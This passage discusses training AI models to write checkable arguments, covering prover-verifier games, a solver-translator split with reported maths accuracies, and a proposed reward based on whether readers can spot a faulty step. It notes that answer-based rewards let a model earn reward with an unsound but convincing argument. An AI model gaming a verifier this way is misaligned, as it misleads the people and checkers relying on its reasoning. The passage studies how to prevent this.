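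According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), about 60 per cent of answers in the original experiment were correct instead of 80. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee trained a "solver" only to get the right answer and a "translator" to rewrite its solution so that a weaker model could check it, keeping the same answer. On school mathematics the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translator 56.9, compared with 22.3 for their version of ordinary prover-verifier training. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement because, as Kim and Lee note, they didn't let the ordinary prover reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

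One drawback of the division is that the translator's explanation might not show how the solver reached its answer. Klenk's condition in the indifference account doesn't require it to, because an argument can reveal good reasons for a conclusion even if its author reached the conclusion some other way.

Neither method fully meets Klenk's demand. Both score a solution by its final answer, so a bad argument for a correct answer can still earn a reward if it convinces the verifier. Developers could reward a model more directly for revealing reasons by measuring what readers can do after reading its argument. On the journals question, they could give some readers the model's argument and others a version with one faulty step, then reward the model according to how well its way of arguing helps readers tell the sound version from the faulty one. A way of arguing that made both versions more convincing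 would earn no reward.

Such a reward would still require knowing which version is faulty, just as prover-verifier training requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write checkable solutions to many such problems might also do so for others, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this. Reference answers are scarce for flattery and personal advice, so the reward would work there only if checkability carried over from other problems.
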